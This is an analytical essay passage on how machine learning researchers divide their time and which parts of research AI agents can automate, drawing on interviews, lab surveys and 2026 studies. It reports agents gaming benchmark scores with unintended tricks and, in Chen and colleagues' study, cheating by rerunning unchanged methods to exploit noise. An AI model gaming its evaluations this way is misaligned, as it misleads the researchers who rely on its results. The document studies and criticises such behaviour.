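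New hardware can bring back old problems. A study that *Leto* (2026) cites found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which would explain most of the increase if errors grow in proportion to it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes clusters built from a newly introduced type of chip, where failures wasted thousands of chip-hours a week. The clusters' users had to diagnose faults and coordinate repairs with the operators instead of developing models.

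## How do machine learning researchers divide their time?

Tools now derive gradients, supply fast GPU code and keep records of runs, but researchers still write, debug and monitor their experiments. The speedup possible from better tools depends on how much of researchers' time this engineering takes. Nobody seems to have published logs of machine learning researchers' hours like those Xia and colleagues collected for programmers. The evidence consists of surveys of data scientists in companies, two small sets of interviews, a staff survey at Anthropic, and counts from 2026 of what AI laboratories' own agents do.

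### The 80% figure

People often say that data scientists, who analyse data and build predictive models for companies, spend 80% of their time preparing data. In 2014 the New York Times gave a range of 50% to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates. The usual source for the 80% figure is a 2016 CrowdFlower report, which surveyed about 80 data scientists. It put cleaning and organising data at 60% of their time, collecting data at 19%, and refining algorithms at 4%.

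CrowdFlower sold data preparation services, so it had a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Its chart was headed "What data scientists spend the most time doing", so the 60% may be the share of people who named cleaning as their most time-consuming task, rather than the share of time they spent on it. Cleaning could be most people's biggest task and still take only a third of their week.

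Anaconda, a company that distributes Python software for data work, later ran much larger surveys in which thousands of people estimated how they divided their time. Loading and cleaning data took about 45% of it in 2020, and data preparation took 39% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The difference from CrowdFlower's figure probably comes more from the survey question than from better tools. The difference matters for the formula because a perfect data preparation tool would make someone 4.8 times as fast if data preparation took 79% of their time, but only 1.6 times as fast if it took 38%.

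Even an accurate figure for how data scientists spend their time would be a poor guide to how researchers spend theirs. A data scientist usually starts with records that a company kept for some other purpose, such as a payroll table that lists one employee under two spellings. A researcher testing a new layer for image recognition usually downloads a standard set of labelled photographs, because she has to compare her result with other people's. Her difficulties start after the data has been prepared, and preparing it is much of the data scientist's work. Researchers who assemble training data for language models are an exception.

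*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, has a similar weakness as evidence. They wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. These percentages measure code, not hours. They also describe products that companies maintain for years, and an experiment that a researcher abandons after a week needs much less glue code. Standard data loaders and experiment trackers have also replaced some of this code since 2015.

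### Interviews with researchers

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) gives the best descriptions of research work. He interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each for Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends. Four had helped develop large language models, and two worked mainly as managers. Owen sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. He counted coding and debugging as part of designing experiments.

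| Work | What the interviewees told Owen about it |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions and planning | Vital, according to six people, but it takes little time of its own |
| Implementing well-defined experiments | From "hours or days in a multi-month project" to 60% of one person's time |
| Debugging | About 70% of the time spent coding, by one person's guess |
| Setting up and monitoring runs | A significant challenge for two people, and hardly an issue for those with small experiments |
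| Analysing results | No figure |
| Studying other people's work | Seven people mentioned it, mostly as reading early in a project |
| Communicating | Six people mentioned it, mostly as informal discussion, with papers often an afterthought |

All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, though senior people did less of both as they took on management. The percentages are weaker evidence than that agreement, because they came from Owen asking how much of their work an AI agent would automate if it could implement and run well-defined experiments. The person who answered 60% had recently spent at least a month on variants of one technique, almost exactly Owen's example. Five of the eight broadly agreed with that answer, and three were close to the low figure. Those three mostly objected that real implementation work is harder and more open-ended than the example, so they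 may spend far more time on engineering than the low figure suggests.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The researchers guessed how much sooner a past project would have finished if 30 digital copies had replaced each employee and every copy had thought 30 times as fast as a person. They also guessed how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment had bugs.

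The formula can turn these guesses into rough shares of elapsed time. If nearly unlimited labour makes a project *S* times as fast, then about 1/*S* or more of the original time went to things that labour couldn't shorten, mainly waiting for experiments to run. If removing bugs makes the experiments *S* times as fast, bugs took 1 − 1/*S* of the time.

| Researcher | Project speedup with nearly unlimited labour | Implied share that labour can't shorten | Speedup of experiments without bugs | Implied share lost to bugs |
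|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% | 1.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 2–10 | 10–50% | 1.5–2 | 33–50% |
| 3 | 8–11 | 9–12% | 2–5 | 50–80% |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 2–5 | 50–80% |
| 5 | No figure | – | 1.05 | 5% |

Five people doing similar jobs estimated the time lost to bugs at between 5% and 80%. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between their projects. The interviewees said that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has more bugs than other work, and that teams catch most bugs in small trials before starting a large run. The estimates were also very uncertain, and the interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks.

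### Reports by staff at Anthropic

Both sets of interviews date from 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. These averages are rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to place the earlier share in one of five bands, such as 20–40%.

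Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, at 55% of respondents, followed by understanding existing code at 42% and adding features at 37%. These figures measure how often people used Claude for a task, not how long the task took. Anthropic also asked how Claude had changed the time people spent on each kind of task. Most categories showed a small net saving and a larger rise in output, but some people spent much more time, often because they had to clean up Claude's code. Anthropic could not tell where the saved hours went, and acknowledged that its categories leave out some of the ways engineers spend their time.

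Respondents also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If they meant shares of time, about 16% of their working week in 2025 went to work they would not otherwise have done. Their weeks therefore already differed from those that people had described to Owen.

Later claims are larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, but considers this likely to be an overstatement. If the model took over only engineering and people did the same work as before, a fourfold gain would mean that engineering had filled at least three quarters of their time. None of Owen's interviewees gave a share that high. The researchers may have misjudged their speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or counted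 work they took on only because it had become quick. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

### What the laboratories count

Two AI companies published figures in September 2026 that could be mistaken for measurements of how researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Until June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The ratio could double without any change in how people spend their day, because running time includes waiting for tests, and four agents trying the same repair are each counted.

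OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long a person would have taken. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The count doesn't show how much human time the tasks still needed, because it treats a one-minute correction to a file name the same as an afternoon spent discovering that the agent tested the model on its training data.

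OpenAI classified its agents' work by activity, using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by the tasks they involve. Epoch AI's version has six phases: decide what to work on, design the research, build code and data, run the training, analyse the results, and communicate them. OpenAI sorted the tokens (small pieces of text) that its agents wrote into these phases. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens.

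Tokens are an even worse measure of a researcher's hours than lines of code. A researcher might spend most of a week choosing a question and write one sentence about it, while an agent writes thousands of lines of code for the experiment in an hour. A token count would then greatly understate the share of her time that went to planning.

OpenAI's evidence on technical support concerns accidental difficulty more directly. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents now solve many of the tool problems that researchers used to take to colleagues, though OpenAI did not measure how many hours those problems had taken.

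Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of each task Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 for no use of AI to 5 for full autonomy. At level 4, "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of a task under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

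The company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective. Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index records who carries out a task, not how long the person involved spends on it, so 26% should not be used as *f* in the formula, where it would give a ceiling of 1.35. Suppose Claude leads three of a researcher's ten tasks. Supervising them might take her two hours a week, or twenty if she checks every line. Checking seems to have become a large part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote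 more, which Anthropic called an example of Amdahl's law.

### Ceilings from the low and high estimates

Owen's interviews still provide the only range of shares that fits the formula. If "hours or days in a multi-month project" means three working days in three months, the low end is about 5%. The high end comes from the person who answered 60% and from others whose descriptions suggested that agents could take over about half of their hours.

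| Engineering share | Speedup if engineering goes 3 times faster | Speedup if it goes 10 times faster | Speedup if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Even the highest estimate is far below Brooks's nine tenths. One of Owen's interviewees considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an optimistic limit for AI that only assists a person, which is equivalent to cutting that person's hours by a sixth to a third.

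These ceilings apply to working hours, and a project can speed up by much less. Suppose each experiment takes a researcher a day to code, two days to run and half a day to analyse. She works a day and a half on it and gets the result after three and a half days. If coding became instantaneous, she would work a third of the hours but get the result only 1.4 times as fast, after two and a half days. She could fill the wait with other experiments if she had enough computing power and enough questions worth testing.

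### Why debugging and waiting are hard to classify

Engineering time is not the same as accidental time either, because debugging can end in a code fix or a research result. Suppose the researcher adds her new layer to the image-recognition network, accuracy doesn't change, and she spends twelve hours finding out why. If a line of code never connected the layer, she has fixed an error of representation, and Brooks would call the time accidental. If the code was right and the layer doesn't help, she has spent the time getting a research result. She can't classify the hours until she finds the cause, which she may never do if she gives up.

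Several of Owen's interviewees described this problem. One asked whether a researcher should believe an agent that reports a failed experiment, since the idea may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. Another found it much harder to debug a program that runs without an error message but gives mathematically wrong results. The person who put debugging at 70% of coding time was counting everything after the first failure. Forethought's interviewees said that, on a broad definition, a bug includes running a flawless experiment and then realising that the question was misguided.

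Some of the coding, which a time log would count as engineering, is essential too. One of Owen's interviewees argued that when researchers try something nobody has done before, writing the program themselves shows them the decisions it involves, and that keeping track of those decisions helps later when something goes wrong.

Waiting is hard to count for a different reason: it may not be work at all. If a researcher reads papers while her network trains, a log of her hours records the reading but not the wait. If she checks that the loss is still falling, the log records monitoring, which one interviewee called "babysitting" and gave as an example of very labour-intensive work.

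Part of a researcher's wait, such as time in a queue for GPUs, is as accidental as the wait for a batch job was. But the training run itself produces her evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the real-world obstacles the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. A faster chip would shorten the run, so by Moseley and Marks's definition this wait is accidental too. But the number of examples the network must see before a small improvement shows up depends on the question she is asking, and no programming tool changes it.

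Owen recommended recording researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time. To help answer Brooks's question, such a study would need to record both how long each experiment took from idea to result and how many hours people worked on it. Researchers would also need to report, after finding the cause of a failure, whether the fault was in the code or the idea.

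## What stays hard in machine learning research when the engineering is automated?

Suppose a coding agent does all the engineering in the image-recognition experiment. It writes the new layer, fixes the bugs it finds, starts the training runs and plots the results. Someone still has to decide whether the layer is worth testing and whether a small gain in accuracy is real. Agents might make those decisions too, and several studies from 2026 tested how well they do.

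### Choosing what to test

A researcher can run a flawless experiment on a question that nobody needed answered. If existing networks already recognise nearly everything in her photographs, a new layer that raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points won't change what anyone builds. It might be far more useful to ask why the networks fail on photographs taken at night, but no program reports an error when she picks the less useful question.

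*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with the work of human research communities. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that a community cites, and 18% in matching its ideas. A low match doesn't by itself show low quality, since a model could spot a good idea that people had overlooked. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The models' proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

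Part of choosing well is predicting what will work, and no theory tells a researcher how accurate a network will be before she trains it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make such predictions, using 288 changes that models had proposed to working solutions for eight past data science contests. One change, for example, averaged in the predictions of a second model and cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models predicted the effect of each change from its description and code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results and correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. It was much better on some contests than on others.

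People may not be much better than models at predicting experimental results. *SciPredict* (2026) tested both on experiments in the natural sciences and found that models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly, and the models could not. Experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they rated feasible to predict and 5% on those they rated infeasible.

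### How many runs does a small improvement need?

The same training program gives a slightly different accuracy each time because it starts from random weights and shuffles the photographs. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, and the new layer raises the average by 0.2 points. If the researcher trains each network once, the network with the new layer will score lower than the one without it about 32% of the time.

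She needs about 16 × (0.3/0.2)² = 36 runs of each network for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by the formula for sizing experiments on programmers.

| True improvement | Runs of each network | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 4 | 8 |
| 0.3 points | 16 | 32 |
| 0.2 points | 36 | 72 |
| 0.1 points | 144 | 288 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. If each run took five or six days, as in the 2012 work of Krizhevsky and colleagues, 72 runs would take one machine about a year. An agent can start all the runs without help, but it can't make them unnecessary. The researcher could get the same accuracy every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, but that wouldn't tell her whether the layer helps with other seeds.

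Noise also makes it easy to fool yourself by trying many things. If she trained the unchanged network 150 times and reported only the best run, that run would typically beat the average by about 0.8 points, four times the real gain from the layer.

### Bugs that lower the score without an error message

Suppose the training program rescales the brightness of every photograph and the evaluation program doesn't. The test images then differ from those the network was trained on, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, but nothing crashes. The researcher may conclude that her layer hurts accuracy. Bansal and colleagues saw a real error of this kind, in which a model implementing an idea set its own time limit, stopped training early and fell back on a trivial prediction.

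These are errors of representation, so Brooks would call them accidental. They are hard to remove because a tool can recognise a wrong score only if somebody knows roughly what the right score is, and the researcher is running the experiment to find that out. Noise also hides the smaller errors. A bug that lowers the score by 0.2 points is as hard to detect as a layer that raises it by 0.2 points, so comparing the faulty program with a corrected one takes 36 runs of each.

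Agents already catch some silent bugs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built a team of AI research agents and compared them with automatic searches that use only the final score. If the gradients grow out of control and ruin a run, such a search may discard a good idea, while an agent can read the training log, correct the settings and try again. These bugs may also be fairly rare in small experiments. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas separately, 58 pairs of results were close, including 25 that were identical, though both models could have made the same mistake.

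### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A benchmark is a standard test whose score stands in for something the researcher wants. For example, she may want a network that recognises boats, but if nearly all the boats in her photographs are on water, a network can score well by detecting water.

Wen and colleagues met this problem repeatedly. Their agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The score ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Both tricks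 raised the score, but the researchers learned nothing about supervision from them. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

Someone has to notice when a score no longer measures the goal, which requires knowing the goal. This is essential work in Brooks's sense, much like working out what a client wants from a payroll program.

### Is scarce computing power accidental or essential?

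The year of waiting for 72 runs is an accidental difficulty by both Brooks's definition and Moseley and Marks's, because enough chips would remove most of the wait.

Compute may stay scarce however many chips there are, because researchers use extra chips to train larger models, and they can't always do the research on small ones instead. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78 on small models, and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, within the noise. They suspected that the problem was how they extracted the model's preferences, and they tried only one method. Still, a researcher who lacks the compute to test at full size may never find out whether her result holds there.

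More chips also shorten some delays more than others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) distinguishes between running many experiments at once and running them one after another. A larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, but the researcher still needs the results of one round to design the next. A project that needs ten one-day rounds will take ten days even with a thousand extra GPUs, unless they also make each run faster.

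Judgement and computing power can partly replace each other. If runs were free and instant, a researcher could test every layer she could think of, while with perfect foresight she would need only one run. The money and time each run takes are therefore accidental difficulties, but the number of runs she needs depends on how hard the question is and how well she chooses what to run.

### What agents achieved when they had a score

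*When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that Anthropic gives each new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and doesn't carry over to real training runs. Still, the exercise shows great progress in one kind of research work, where an agent can change the code, time it and try again.

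Wen and colleagues tested agents on a problem that people had found difficult. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data but did only half as well on programming data.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round safety rules. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a combined score on three to five benchmarks. They could see one another's results and continued for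 up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved the models' behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that agents developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven failures they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of them the agent tried to exploit the noise by rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher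 score.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports a similar success with an agent that lowered the rate of safety failures such as flattery and political bias. The agents in all these studies could quickly check whether a change had helped, just as the new program in the Bun port could be checked against the old one.

### What happened without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score attached. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has become less accurate when nobody has the correct answers yet. For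 each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for their own running costs, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did the engineering, with human help only for logistics and a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

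The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

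Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's agent software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

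Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published what they could share from the runs so that others can judge it.

### Does the score explain the difference?

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, as did Kirgis and colleagues, so a stronger model can't explain why Chen's agents did better. But Chen's agents only had to improve a small model, while Kirgis's had to meet the standards of a leading conference. Chen's agents also got results after half an hour of training and could try again many times.

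*TasteVal* tests research judgement on tasks that have a score, which helps to separate the difficulty of judgement from the difficulty of working without a score. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight machine learning problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran everything. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing time (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). An agent can therefore choose experiments better than experts, at least when somebody has chosen the problem and each experiment gives quick feedback. The difficulty seems to remain where an agent must judge its progress without a score.

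Anthropic studied judgement in everyday research, where there is often no fixed score. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged each suggestion against the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestions were rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been a good one, models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates hold more generally, a model would make the better choice at least half the time only if more than two thirds of a researcher's decisions were detours.

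The evidence fits the idea that agents do much better with a score, but nobody in these studies gave the same agents the same problem with and without one. Researchers could run this test fairly easily with the ten misbehaviours that Chen and colleagues studied. They would give one group of agents the benchmark scores and another only a description of the misbehaviour, then compare the two groups' methods on tests that neither group had seen.

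### Can feedback and cheap experiments replace judgement?

The strongest argument against treating judgement as a permanent limit is that people also learn it from feedback. A researcher gets better at choosing experiments by running many and seeing which fail, and an agent can see far more results than any person. In *TasteVal*, the models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

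Some researchers already train models to judge ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports a model that learned from citations to predict which papers would be influential, and that also worked on fields absent from its training. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used predicted citations to train a model that proposes ideas. In both cases the evidence that the new ideas are better is an estimate of their impact, and a real test would be to carry them out.

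Agents may also not need good judgement if they can try enough ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that cheap experiments might let agents "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take a very good researcher. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the human ideas made no difference. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI is incremental, since researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

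Whether this works depends on what an experiment costs. Suppose one in five of a person's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. The person spends eight hours on each idea at $150 an hour, and the agent spends two hours at $4 an hour. Both rates come from Chen and colleagues. The table shows the average cost of finding one idea that works.

| Computing cost of testing one idea | Person | Agent |
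|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6,025 | $650 |
| $125 | $6,625 | $6,650 |
| $5,000 | $31,000 | $250,400 |

The success rates and hours are invented, but similar numbers would give the same pattern. The agent has a large advantage when experiments are cheap, but choosing ideas well is the better approach when they are expensive. Noise further favors good choices. If each idea needs 36 runs, the agent is cheaper only when a single run costs less than about $3.50.

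The agents in Chen's study ran short experiments. At half an hour each, training 150 methods takes 75 hours of GPU time. If each method had needed a week, the total would have been nearly three years. Chen and colleagues expect slow experiments to matter for safety research, because some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days.

Forecasts could ease the shortage of computing power by screening out weak ideas. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of machine learning programs using little enough computing power to screen many candidates. Bansal and colleagues calculate that a researcher who tested only the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea, assuming that predictions and results follow a bell curve.

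Trying many ideas also produces false successes. At the usual significance level, a useless idea looks like an improvement about 2.5% of the time, so 49 useless ideas produce about 1.2 false successes on average. The one good idea among the fifty is detected 80% of the time, so most of the agent's apparent successes would be false. Fresh runs of the few apparent winners would expose most of the false ones and take little compute.

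Repeated runs don't help if the benchmark itself is wrong. A network that detects water instead of boats will score well every time if all the boats in the benchmark are on water. Anthropic therefore expects that the main bottleneck in safety research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them, and Wen and colleagues think it is already moving. Designing a good measure is hardest for problems that nobody has noticed yet, because agents then have nothing to optimise, as Chen and colleagues point out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such loosely defined tasks, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't, and more computing power would only let them repeat the same flawed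 test.
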